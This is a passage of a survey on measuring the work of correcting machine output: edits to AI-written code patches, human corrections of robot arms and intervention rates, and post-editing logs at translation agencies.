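People's judgments agree closely with this distance. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority preferred one repair, it was the one with the lower excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness to the original. This is the best result for a distance in any of the code studies here, but it applies to ease of review among repairs that already pass. Zhu and colleagues also measured excess by lines and by syntax trees, and both gave much the same ranking as tokens.

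Even when faults are planted, the reference may not be the smallest possible fix. One model trained on minimal repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference in 21.3% of its correct repairs of unfamiliar faults.

In real projects, a larger patch may be more complete. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches by agents using 18 models in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers. But 61% of the edits beyond the necessary code were tests and 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. For code alone, the ratio was 0.86, so the agents changed slightly less than the developers.

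To find unnecessary code, the researchers removed each block of a patch in turn and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in an agent's patch could be removed this way with the tests still passing, compared with about 14% in a developer's. Whether a block was removable predicted fairly well whether it was outside the functions the developers had changed. Block size predicted this no better than chance.

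Removable code can still do harm. Of the agents' removable blocks that the researchers probed further, 89% changed how the program behaved, for example by suppressing an error on inputs that the tests didn't include. Some removable code may also be wanted. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if removing it would undo something the developers' patch did, the agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than the developers to 4.5 points worse. Whether agents or developers appear to write more unnecessary code therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has checked what the code is for.

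Making patches smaller can also break them. In *Refine After Generation* (2026), asking Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten patches reduced their size but broke the fixes for 29 to 44 of the issues each repair system had solved. A model trained to shorten patches cut the average excess in patch size from 242% to 4% while mostly preserving or improving correctness.

### What programmers find useful

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022) asked whether passing tests or closeness to a correct program better matches what programmers value. They showed 49 professional programmers code that five older models had written for HumanEval exercises, alongside a reference answer. The programmers rated how useful each model's code would be as a starting point, then how much effort it would take to correct.

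| Measure | Correlation with rated usefulness |
|---|---|
| Low effort to correct, as judged by the programmer | 0.94 |
| Tests and edit similarity combined | 0.70 |
| Passing the tests | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity to the reference | 0.48 |

Edit similarity is 1 minus the ratio of the character-level Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. The combined score gives full marks to code that passes and gives failing code partial credit based on its edit similarity. It did better than either measure alone because failing code is often still useful. Programmers rated 42% of the failing solutions at least somewhat useful. In one example, the only thing missing from the code was a call to take the absolute value of its input.

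Passing tests also predicted the judged effort better than edit similarity did (0.62 against 0.48), even though similarity is supposed to reflect the number of changes. But Dibia and colleagues measured the distance to an independently written reference, and such distances predicted effort only weakly in translation too. The result therefore doesn't show that tests would predict effort better than the distance to a correction of the model's own code would.

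The correlation of 0.94 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person gave both ratings, one after the other, and nobody corrected any code. The researchers deliberately over-represented exercises where tests and similarity disagreed, so an ordinary mix would give different correlations. And a high usefulness rating doesn't mean that an error is minor, since code with one hidden fault is a good starting point for a programmer who will check it but dangerous for one who won't.

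### Estimated repair time

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, measured the work of repair in minutes. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The agent submitted each solution as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge or send back. The agent passed the human developers' tests in 38% of its attempts.

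METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 could be merged without changes. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one mergeable. For the four that had passed, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15 minutes, which implies an average of about 48 minutes for the other 11. The original developers had taken 1.3 hours on average, so repairing even a passing solution would take about a third of that time.

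Most of that work had little to do with what the tests checked. All four passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had not caught. METR describes three of the 15 in detail:

| Task | State of the agent's core code | Estimated repair time |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting up text that contains emoji | Works like the human version but is longer | 15 minutes |
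| Generating example values for a type that has an alias | Ignores settings the user has registered; fails two tests | 20 minutes |
| Calling a function on each item of an array | Works, with small differences where the task was unclear | 30 minutes |

The solution with the functional fault has the middle estimate of repair time and lacks only four lines that the human version has. The solution with the longest estimate works. Repair time adds information to a test result and to the distance between two functions, because it includes the tests, documentation and tidying that a project requires. But ranking solutions by repair time doesn't put the most serious fault first, because a missing page of documentation can take longer to write than a wrong result takes to fix.

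These are also estimates of repairs that never took place. The reviewers, who were not the projects' maintainers, made them by comparing each pull request with the human solution, and METR calls the figures very rough. An estimate can't include a fault that the reviewer overlooked but that someone doing the repair might run into, and it can't show how much repair times vary between people. Experts' expectations can also be systematically wrong, as when the translators overestimated how much editing long sentences would need. Only four solutions passed, so one unusual case could shift their average repair time of 26 minutes considerably. Coding agents have improved so much since early 2025 that the figures are no guide to how much repair current ones need.

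### Whether maintainers would merge the code

In a larger study, published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-generated pull requests. These addressed 95 issues and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know which pull requests came from a model. METR told them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

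The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this strictness or inconsistency, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% acceptance scores 50%. The correction narrowed the gap between the share of issues with a solution that passed the tests and the share with a mergeable solution from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. By the corrected figures, maintainers would not merge about half of the solutions that pass the tests.

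METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which is based on only 47 patches. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be between 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 30 points. Even so, there isn't much doubt that a gap exists. The correction also assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good patches from people and from models.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches were verbose or broke the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some passed the tests but didn't resolve the issue. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor but also had more rejections for failures of core functionality. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. A merge decision, like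 a test result, is pass or fail, so a clumsy patch and a broken one count the same unless someone also records the reason.

The maintainers also rated how far each patch had come towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%, which is closer to a measure of distance. Counting every patch above 80% as a success gave nearly the same gap, so the rejections were not mainly about minor finishing work. But unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and the maintainers didn't go on to repair the patches, so the study doesn't show how much work it would take to finish them.

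### Measured repair time

Experiments that timed people working with automatic patches used older tools. In *Program Repair* (2022), participants took an average of 10.3 minutes to assess an incorrect patch, but even a correct one took 7.3 minutes.

Cambronero, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches*, found an even weaker link between distance and time. They asked two groups of developers to repair faults in C programs and showed both groups the faulty line. One group also received five automatic patches, one of which was correct. That group was neither faster nor more often right. The developers still concentrated on understanding the fault and how each patch related to the original code. So a patch at distance zero from the correct program can take as much work to use as writing the fix. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid*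 (2020) observes that a wrong patch, on the other hand, may save time by pointing to the right place.

*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) reports average repair times of between 3.75 and 7.60 minutes, but these are estimates rather than measurements of anyone's work. They come from SonarQube, a program that inspects code and assigns a time to each problem it finds. Since the calculation uses only the code, it is closer to a weighted error count than to a process-based measure. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) reports an average of 15 minutes per failed project. This figure comes from real debugging, but the researchers did the debugging themselves and give only a rough average.

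Recent logs are much larger, but they record elapsed time, which includes breaks and other work. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,614 edits by 1,141 developers to model-suggested code they had accepted. The median edit history lasted 49.7 minutes from the first recorded version to the last, and the longest lasted 283.5 days. Developers mostly either kept a suggestion nearly whole or deleted it, and they abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes. Deleting a suggestion takes very little work but produces the largest possible distance, and it may mean only that the developer had changed plans.

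Rounds of rework are easier to count than minutes. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tested whether the number of rounds predicts errors that get past review. Of 4,505 agent pull requests that they could follow for 30 days after merging, 4.5% needed a later fix. Among pull requests in the same project, after adjusting for the number of files, those with ten times as many commits (saved batches of changes) had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. Those with ten times as many lines changed after the first version had only 1.3 times the odds, and time under review had no significant effect.

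However, a tenfold difference in commits is rare, since most of these pull requests had only a few. By the researchers' formula, going from one commit to two raises the odds by about 37%, slightly more than a tenfold increase in changed lines does. The number of commits therefore seems a better warning of remaining errors than the number of changed lines. But the difference in commits disappeared when the researchers pooled all the projects. They also didn't grade the later fixes by severity, so fixing a misspelt label counts as much as fixing a security hole.

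## Studies of people correcting robots

Translators and programmers usually correct a machine's finished output, but people often correct a robot while it is still moving. The correction keeps the robot from completing its original movement, so researchers have to fill in the rest from the robot's plan. For example, if an arm is carrying a red block to a blue hole and someone diverts it halfway, researchers compare the planned route with the route the arm took.

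A person can correct a robot arm by pushing or pulling it, if the arm gives way to pressure. They can also steer it remotely, often with a SpaceMouse, a knob that tilts and slides in every direction. An operator can also take over completely, or stop the robot and reset it. Each method leaves the original path, the corrected path and a record of the work, much as editing a sentence leaves two versions and a record of the edits.

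### Distances between paths

A path is a list of positions at successive moments. The simplest distance adds up the squared gaps between the corrected path ξ_h and the robot's path ξ_r:

‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖² = Σ (gap at moment *t*)².

Suppose a robot plans to carry a mug 50 cm above a table at five successive points, and a person pushes it down so that the heights become 50, 40, 30, 40 and 50 cm. The gaps between the planned and corrected heights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 metres, so the distance, which is the sum of the squared gaps, is 0.06 square metres.

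This distance compares positions moment by moment, so a robot that follows the right route a second late scores badly. Dynamic time warping avoids this problem by matching the points of the two paths in order while letting one path run faster than the other. A third option is to measure only the gap between the endpoints.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) compared 353,500 random pairs of human corrections to a robot arm. The time-warping distance between two corrections, which compares their routes, had a correlation of only 0.02 with the distance between their endpoints. Although the pairs matched corrections with each other rather than with the original movements, they show that similar routes need not end in similar places. The right measure therefore depends on the task, since the endpoint matters when putting a block in a hole and the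 route matters when carrying coffee past a laptop.

The corrected path may also be a poor standard. Someone steering a robot acts in real time, without a translator's chance to reread a sentence before accepting it. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks and intervened when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. By the researchers' reference score, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. A large gap between the two actions is therefore weak evidence that the robot's action was wrong.

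### Force, duration and number of interventions

Studies of people correcting robots measure the work of correction by the force a person applies, how long they apply it, the number and length of their interventions, and when each one begins. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, measured effort by adding up the absolute value of the torque (turning force) that the person applied to the joints at each moment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, integrated the torque over time and then took the size of the result. The two formulas give different results if someone overshoots and pushes back. Five units of torque for one second in each direction make 10 by the first formula and 0 by the second.

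Force also depends on how the robot is set up. Many arms that work near people use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring centred on its planned path. The force needed to hold it away from the path is roughly

force = stiffness × displacement.

To hold the arm 10 cm off its path, a person must apply 10 newtons if its stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and 20 newtons if its stiffness is 200 newtons per metre. The effort doubles even though the error and the path distance are the same.

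The work of correcting a robot also depends on what it does after the person lets go. Bajcsy and colleagues had ten people correct an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high above a table, or moved it over a laptop. In one condition, the arm returned to its planned path after each push, so people had to keep pushing. In the other, it used the push to change its plan. The second condition took significantly less force and less time, and the movement came closer to the one the researchers had shown the participants beforehand. On a seven-point scale for how little correcting the robot needed, the average was 5.10 for the arm that changed its plan and 1.25 for the other.

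Both robots started with the same errors, so total effort measured how well the robot responded to correction as much as how wrong it had been. Two laboratories therefore can't compare effort figures unless their robots respond to correction in the same way.

### A push as evidence about the goal

The learning robot in this experiment used a model that has become standard in research on physical corrections. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give a fuller derivation. The model assumes that the person wants to maximise

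reward = θ · φ − λ‖u_H‖².

Here φ is a list of features of the movement, such as the mug's height and tilt, and θ gives each feature a weight. The person knows the weights, but the robot has only a guess. The last term is a penalty for effort, where u_H is the torque the person applies and λ sets how much effort counts against improvement in the task. People who weigh effort against improvement this way push only when the robot's error is large enough to justify the effort, so a push is evidence about θ.

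The robot uses this evidence in four steps:

1. It plans the path ξ_r that is best under its current guess at the weights.
2. When the person pushes, it spreads the push over neighbouring points to estimate the path ξ_h that the person intended. Without this step, only the point the person touched would move.
3. It treats an intended path as more probable the more it improves the task, and as less probable the further it lies from ξ_r. The probability is proportional to exp(θ · Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²), where Φ is the total of each feature along the path. Distance stands in for effort.
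4. It looks for the weights that best explain the correction without straying far from the earlier guess. After some approximation, this gives the update rule

new θ = old θ + α × (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)),

where α sets the size of the learning step.

In the mug example, the heights along the robot's path add up to 2.5 metres and those along the corrected path to 2.1. If the weight on height was 0 and α is 0.5, the new weight is 0.5 × (2.1 − 2.5) = −0.2. Height now counts against a path, so the robot plans a lower route for the rest of the task.

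Suppose the push also tilted the mug slightly, raising the total tilt from 0 to 0.3. If the weight on tilt was −1, it becomes −0.85, which reduces the robot's penalty for spilling coffee even though the person only wanted the mug lower. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To prevent it, they update only the weight of the feature that the person most probably meant to change. In the simplified version of their method, that is the feature that changed most, which here is height.

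The effort term drops out of the update rule because it doesn't contain θ. The model uses distance to judge how plausible a correction is, but distance doesn't directly affect the robot's estimate of the goal, which depends on which features changed and by how much. The strength of the push still matters indirectly, through the size of those changes. If the person pushes the mug down twice as far, to 50, 30, 10, 30 and 50 cm, the new weight on height is −0.4 instead of −0.2.

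### Learning from the direction of a push

Learning in proportion to the strength of a push works only if people can judge how hard to push. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, argue that this gets harder as the robot improves. Suppose an arm is 10 cm to the right of where it should be, and the penalty grows with the square of the gap. Any leftward push that moves it less than 20 cm is an improvement. Once the arm is only 1 cm off, a leftward push that moves it more than 2 cm makes things worse, even though left is still the correct direction.

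The same holds for more complicated movements. The range of helpful push sizes shrinks as the robot approaches the desired path, while the helpful directions always fill half the space of possible pushes. Jin and colleagues therefore discard the size of each push and use only its direction. Each push rules out every set of weights under which its direction would not have been an improvement. The robot picks weights near the centre of the remaining region, moves, and waits for another correction. With *r* weights to learn, each correction removes at least 1/*r* of the region's volume. With four weights, ten corrections leave at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the original volume.

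They compared the directional method with the standard update rule on a simulated pendulum, using artificial corrections of three sizes. With corrections of size 0.00125, the standard rule approached the desired movement and then, after about 30 corrections, moved sharply away from it. It was stable at 0.001, and stable but slow at 0.0008. The directional method converged at all three sizes. The standard rule used a fixed α, and one that shrank over time might have reduced the effect.

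In the simulation, the standard rule with corrections of size 0.001 made the robot's path match the desired one, but the weights the robot had learned were still wrong. A robot can therefore have a path distance of zero on one task and still make errors on another.

Seventeen volunteers then used both methods in two computer games. In one they taught a robot arm to avoid an obstacle, and in the other they taught a small drone to fly through a gate.

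| Game | Measure | Direction only | Size and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% |
| Robot arm | Corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Drone | Successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Drone | Corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

Participants made corrections with a keyboard, and the "size" of a correction was how long they held down a key. That is harder to judge than a push on a real robot arm, where a person can feel the resistance. The methods also differ in how they search for the weights, so ignoring size may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the same kind of initial error took about three times as many corrections with one learning method as with the other, so a count of corrections, like total force, partly measures how well the robot learns.

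### Effort, precision and missed corrections

The standard model assumes that people trade effort against precision. Wang and colleagues tested this with 60 people, who each supervised a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to place coloured shapes in matching holes. Without help, a competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75% of the placements and an incompetent one in 25%. The arm's motion was also varied between predictable, legible and illegible. Predictable motion took a short, efficient route. Legible motion exaggerated the route so that an observer could tell early which hole the arm was heading for, and illegible motion first headed towards the wrong holes.

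Precision measured how close the gripper came to the correct position and angle by the end of the first correction. The table gives the rank correlation between precision and physical effort.

| Motion | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Illegible | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Legible | 0.07 | 0.01 |

All six correlations are positive, which Wang and colleagues take as support for the assumed trade-off. But even the highest, 0.18, is weak and accounts for only about 3% of the variation. By a rough calculation, only two of the correlations, 0.17 and 0.18, are clearly different from zero.

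For the incompetent robot, the link was significantly weaker with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.0075). However, the study lists eleven such comparisons, and multiplying the p-value by eleven, a strict way to allow for them, gives about 0.08. The analysis also treats repeated corrections by the same person as independent, which can make p-values too low. It is safer to conclude that effort is a poor guide to precision under all six conditions.

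The robot's record also affected whether people intervened. They failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's planned failures, compared with 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. They needlessly corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's planned successes, compared with 2.0% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot more, and so to miss more of its failures and needlessly correct fewer of its successes. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt.

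Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more harm to learning than needless ones. A needless correction still guides the arm to the right hole, whereas a robot may treat a missed failure as a success and repeat it. The argument is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the robot was following a fixed script and only appeared to the participants to be learning from them.

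### The moment of intervention

People also corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one. With legible motion, they stepped in on the competent robot after 13.6 seconds on average, when 16% of the planned path remained, and on the incompetent robot after 14.8 seconds, when 4% remained. Predictable motion gave a similar result. Both robots had the same kinds of planned failures, so the difference seems to come from people's expectations. But part of it may come from needless corrections, which were more common with the competent robot.

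Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald asked whether a robot can use the moment of intervention to work out the goal sooner. They had data from 120 people, with 7,435 placements and 3,585 corrections. One model estimated the goal from where the person took hold of the gripper and how they first moved it. Another used only the moment of intervention, and a third used both.

By Bayes' rule, a goal becomes more probable if it makes an intervention at the observed moment more likely. Suppose a person's first movement fits the red and blue holes equally well. If red is the right hole, the robot's path already looks wrong, and the chance that someone intervenes at this moment is 0.3. If blue is right, the path looks nearly correct and the chance is 0.1. The probability of red is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

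The researchers scored each model by how far its estimate of the goal's location diverged from the actual range of successful placements. They repeated the test on 50 random divisions of the data. For corrections made in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned path, the combined model had significantly lower divergence than either of the others. When they included the last-moment corrections, the combined model did worse than the model based on position and movement alone. Timing added nothing once the person had let go of the gripper, because people nearly always released it close to the right hole.

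So the timing of an intervention helps only briefly, while the goal is still in doubt. Many people in this experiment waited until the end to intervene, and corrections made even earlier than those in the 70% set made up only 6.5% of the data.

In a separate test of what prompts people to intervene, the researchers trained a neural network to predict when they would step in from seven features of the robot's motion, then removed the features one at a time. Removing the robot's distance from the goal improved predictions for corrections in the first 70% to 90% of the path. Removing the measure of whether the arm was heading straight for the goal made predictions worse at 80% and 90%. People seem to react more to a robot that is moving in an unexpected way than to one that is far from where it should be.

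### Intervention rate as a score

Researchers who train robots with human help increasingly report the intervention rate, usually

intervention rate = steps under human control / all steps.

The amount of human intervention a robot needs is comparable to the time a translator spends editing, and makers of self-driving cars report something similar as disengagements. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) uses the average over five successive attempts as its main measure, which falls to nearly zero as the robot learns. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) reports the average time and distance between interventions. Its walking robots moved autonomously for over 90% of the time or 80% of the distance, and most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds or covered less than 5 metres.

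Small differences in definition can change the result. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calculates the share of steps a person controls in each attempt, then averages those shares. If a person controls all 10 steps of one attempt and none of the 90 steps of another, this gives 50%, while pooling the steps gives 10%.

Comparisons between robots also depend on whether interventions are counted by time or by task. In *Habilis-β* (2026), the company Tommoro Robotics measures the average time between interventions in an hour of continuous work. In simulation, its robot went 39.2 seconds between interventions and a competing model 30.5, not a large difference. But the company's robot completed 572.6 tasks an hour and the competitor 120.5, so it needed about one intervention for every six tasks, compared with roughly one per task for the competitor.

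A low intervention rate doesn't by itself mean that the robot does its job well. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training a robot arm on five tasks, such as inserting a memory module and folding a towel, and measured the intervention rate during training and success afterwards.

| Training method | Human intervention rate | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Human corrections | 34.3% | 81% |
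| Human corrections, with failure prediction and recovery | 24.6% | 77% |
| Human corrections, with a model that intervenes first | 14.6% | 88% |

Adding failure prediction cut the rate by more than a quarter, but success fell from 81% to 77%. That drop is small enough that it could easily be chance. A robot trained on demonstrations alone needed no interventions during training and succeeded 54% of the time.

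The lowest human intervention rate in the table comes from a system in which a second model takes over when progress stalls. Those takeovers don't count as human interventions, so the rate no longer reflects how often the policy needed correcting. People do less work and success also rose, but the policy may go wrong just as often. A related system, *UniIntervene++* (2026), also reports the share of time each component was in control, which makes it possible to see when work shifts from people to a model.

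Rules and thresholds can also change the rate. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the robot decides when to ask for help, so a designer can lower the rate by making it ask less often. The survey warns that the rate is highly sensitive to such thresholds and recommends publishing them with the rate.

When people choose when to intervene, the intervention rate depends on their instructions. The operators in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) followed a written procedure. After a severe deviation, they were to let the robot explore within its safety limits until time ran out. They were to step in only after five failures in a row, and then control the robot for the whole next attempt. Under this rule, some of the worst movements have an intervention rate of zero.

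Even without such a rule, the correction rate can understate the gap between good and bad robots. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the incompetent robot planned three times as many failures as the competent one, but people corrected it only 2.6 times as often, according to counts in the paper's appendix. The average rates of missed and needless corrections imply a ratio of only about 2.1.

### Severity in size, urgency and frequency

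The standard model gives some reason to expect that larger corrections go with more serious errors. If people push only when the improvement is worth the effort, then

improvement ≥ λ × (distance moved)².

A large correction therefore implies at least a fairly large improvement, but a small correction may also bring a large one.

Suppose λ is 0.05 and an arm in open space is taking an inefficient route. Each centimetre of correction improves the route by 1 point. After subtracting effort, the person gains most by moving the arm 10 cm, which improves the route by 10 points. Another arm is about to hit someone's hand, and moving it 2 cm avoids an injury worth 100 points. Moving it further takes effort and gains nothing, so the person moves it 2 cm. The more serious error has one-fifth of the displacement and, when distances are squared, one twenty-fifth of the score. As with the missing "not",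 a person who behaves exactly as the model assumes will make only a small correction to a dangerous error if that is enough.

Jin and colleagues distinguish these two quantities. Their "trajectory error" is the distance between the robot's path and the desired one, while their "cost regret" is how much worse the robot's path is under the true weights. Cost regret would rank the two arms correctly if the weights reflected harm. The researchers chose the true weights in their pendulum simulation, but with a real person, the robot has to infer them from the corrections.

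How soon a person corrects a robot is an ambiguous sign of how serious the error is. People should react quickly to danger, but an early correction may only mean that the robot usually does well and the person noticed something odd. A late one may mean that the person was giving a bad robot a chance, or that the danger appeared late. Reaction speed would be more informative if researchers timed it from the moment the error became visible, but the studies here time it from the start of the movement.

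How often people intervene mostly reflects how often the robot gets stuck. In *Q-OIL*, people tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, which is inconvenient but rarely dangerous. *Habilis-β* counts a task that runs over its time limit and an emergency stop as one intervention each. A robot that freezes ten times an hour would therefore score worse than one that nearly hits someone two times an hour.

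Simulation offers a more direct approach. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates programs that raise an alarm when a robot is failing, restores the simulation to a saved moment and compares what happens when the robot continues, attempts a recovery, or stops and resets. If the robot would have succeeded anyway, the stop was needless and required a reset and another attempt. The difference between the outcomes measures how much the intervention mattered, regardless of how far anyone moved the arm or how quickly they reacted. To turn this into a measure of severity, researchers would also have to weight each outcome by how bad it is, so that a dropped block counted for less than an injured hand.

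None of these experiments planted robot errors that varied in how dangerous they were and compared how people corrected them. Sarti's team made that kind of comparison with critical errors in translations. Wang and colleagues came closest with robots by planning the failures, but every failure left a block in the wrong place.

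## Records from translation and software work

Translation agencies and software companies log corrections as part of their ordinary work, so their records are much larger than those of any experiment. The records also include work done under deadlines, with breaks and for paying customers, conditions that laboratories leave out. But two people rarely correct the same draft, and nobody knows how many errors each draft contained. When the recorded amount of correction falls, it is hard to tell whether the machine improved or something else changed.

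### Speed and distance at a translation agency

Terribile (2023), in *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, analysed two and a half years of records from TranslateMedia, a translation agency. The records cover 879 freelance linguists and 90 million words in 11 language pairs. The linguists translated about 66 million words from scratch and post-edited the other 24 million, mostly marketing texts.

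The agency's software recorded each linguist's speed in words per hour and two edit distances, both as a percentage of characters changed. The narrower distance covers only edits to machine translation. The wider one also covers edits to repeated sentences and to matches from the translation memory, a store of earlier translations that the software reuses.

Terribile compared speed and distance with a statistic called Kendall's tau-b. It takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether the job with more editing was also the faster one. Apart from an adjustment for ties, it is

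tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A value of −1 would mean the more heavily edited job was always slower. Terribile found −0.37 for the narrower distance and −0.19 for the wider one. Ignoring ties, the more heavily edited job was therefore slower in about 68% of pairs by the first measure and 60% by the second, compared with 50% by chance.

Tau is usually closer to zero than Spearman's rank correlation, the more common measure. For bell-shaped data, the two values correspond to Spearman correlations of about −0.53 and −0.28. Even after conversion, the link is weaker than the one Scarton and colleagues found between HTER and time per word.

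Terribile suggests that the wider distance does worse because the agency locks exact matches from the translation memory, so editing and time are unrelated in those sentences. This explanation is uncertain because, if the locked words count towards the length of the job, they make the job look both faster and less edited, which should strengthen the correlation. Repetition may be a better explanation. A linguist corrects a repeated sentence once and the software copies the correction everywhere else, so one quick fix can add a lot to the distance. For English-Polish, the correlation with the wider distance was even slightly positive, at 0.05.

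Some of the recorded speeds are impossible. In the fastest English-Polish job that Terribile checked, the linguist apparently post-edited 9,721 words an hour while changing about a fifth of the text. Someone who read the original and the translation at top reading speed, without editing anything, would get through only about 9,900. Technical faults can produce such values, as can linguists working outside the agency's software.

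Terribile identified these outliers as jobs whose speed fell outside the range of the middle half of the jobs by more than one and a half times that range's width. With the outliers included, English-Polish post-editing was on average 18% faster than translating from scratch, but without them it was 4% slower. Removing them hardly changed the overall correlation with the narrower distance, from −0.367 to −0.355, because tau uses only the order of the jobs, so an implausibly fast job counts simply as the fastest.

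The linguists' averages also differed widely. The middle half covered a range of 616 words an hour for post-editing and 394 for translating from scratch. But in hours per thousand words, post-editing varied less, with a range of 1.27 hours against 1.62. The order reverses because the same increase in words per hour saves more time for a slow worker. Going from 250 to 500 words an hour saves two hours per thousand words, while going from 1,000 to 1,250 saves 12 minutes. Terribile attributes much of the variation to skill and working habits, but the linguists also had different texts and languages, and the records can't show how much each factor contributed.

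A second linguist revised every translation. Revisers were 38% faster on post-edited texts than on texts translated from scratch, although the agency set the same standard for both. Terribile suggests that the post-edited texts may have contained fewer errors, perhaps because the agency chose easier material for machine translation, or that revisers may have checked them less carefully. The log would look the same either way, but less careful checking would leave more errors for the reader.

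### Why averaging can raise a correlation

Marg's *The Trials and Tribulations of Predicting Machine Translation Post-Editing Productivity* (2016) reports a closer link at another translation agency, Welocalize, where edit distance correlated strongly with productivity in tests. Marg doesn't give a figure for the correlation, and warns that both measures depend heavily on how the individual translator edits.

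Marg's correlation was for whole documents, and averaging over a document can strengthen a correlation considerably. Suppose the time per word for a sentence has one part that rises linearly with distance, with a variance (a measure of spread) of 4, and an unrelated part with a variance of 12. Distance then accounts for 4/16 of the variation, so the correlation for sentences is √0.25, or 0.5.

If 1 of the 4 units of related variance comes from differences between documents, averaging over documents of 50 sentences each keeps that unit and shrinks the other 3 to 3/50, leaving 1.06. The unrelated variance shrinks from 12 to 12/50, or 0.24. The correlation becomes √(1.06/1.30), or 0.90, although distance predicts the time for a single sentence no better than before.

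The gain disappears if too much of the unrelated part comes from the editor, who is the same throughout the document. If 3 of the 12 units come from the editor and 9 vary from sentence to sentence, the document correlation is √(1.06/(1.06 + 3 + 0.18)), which is 0.5 again. Terribile's figures are for whole jobs, so differences between linguists may be one reason they are low. Editors can also raise the correlation if some of them both rewrite more and work more slowly, because distance will then rise with time across documents even when all the drafts are equally good.

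Marg planned to repeat the analysis sentence by sentence, and gives an example of differences that can be lost in a document average. In a two-word phrase, an editor updates an old German spelling with two character edits. In a ten-word sentence, the editor replaces a wrong three-digit number with the right two-digit one, which takes three edits, or about 3% of the text. Correcting the number changes a far smaller percentage of the text, even though that error is harder to spot and matters more.

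### Time to Edit

The translation company Translated prefers to measure time. Its metric, Time to Edit, is the time per word that a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated segment. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, which accompanied a conference talk in 2022, describes records of over 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers. The average Time to Edit had fallen in a nearly straight line since 2014. The company projected that it would reach one second per word, about the time a professional spends checking a colleague's translation that needs no changes.

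The most recent figure comes from a press report, OKDiario's *This singularity could arrive in just four years* (2026), which puts Time to Edit at about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 and "closer to 2 seconds" today. If the second figure is from 2026, a linear trend would reach one second in about seven more years, not the four in the headline. The headline fits better if the figure dates from around 2022.

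Translated sells machine translation, so it has a commercial interest in the trend. Its *Time to Edit (TTE)* promotes the measure as an industry standard alongside the company's own products. The company chose both the measure and the data, keeping six widely used languages and leaving out large customers' jobs, sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, and sentences that nobody edited.

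Leaving out the unedited sentences could make progress look slower than it is. Suppose five sentences take one second per word to correct and five take three, for an average of two. If a better system gets the five easy ones right, they drop out and the average rises to three, although the editor has less to do.

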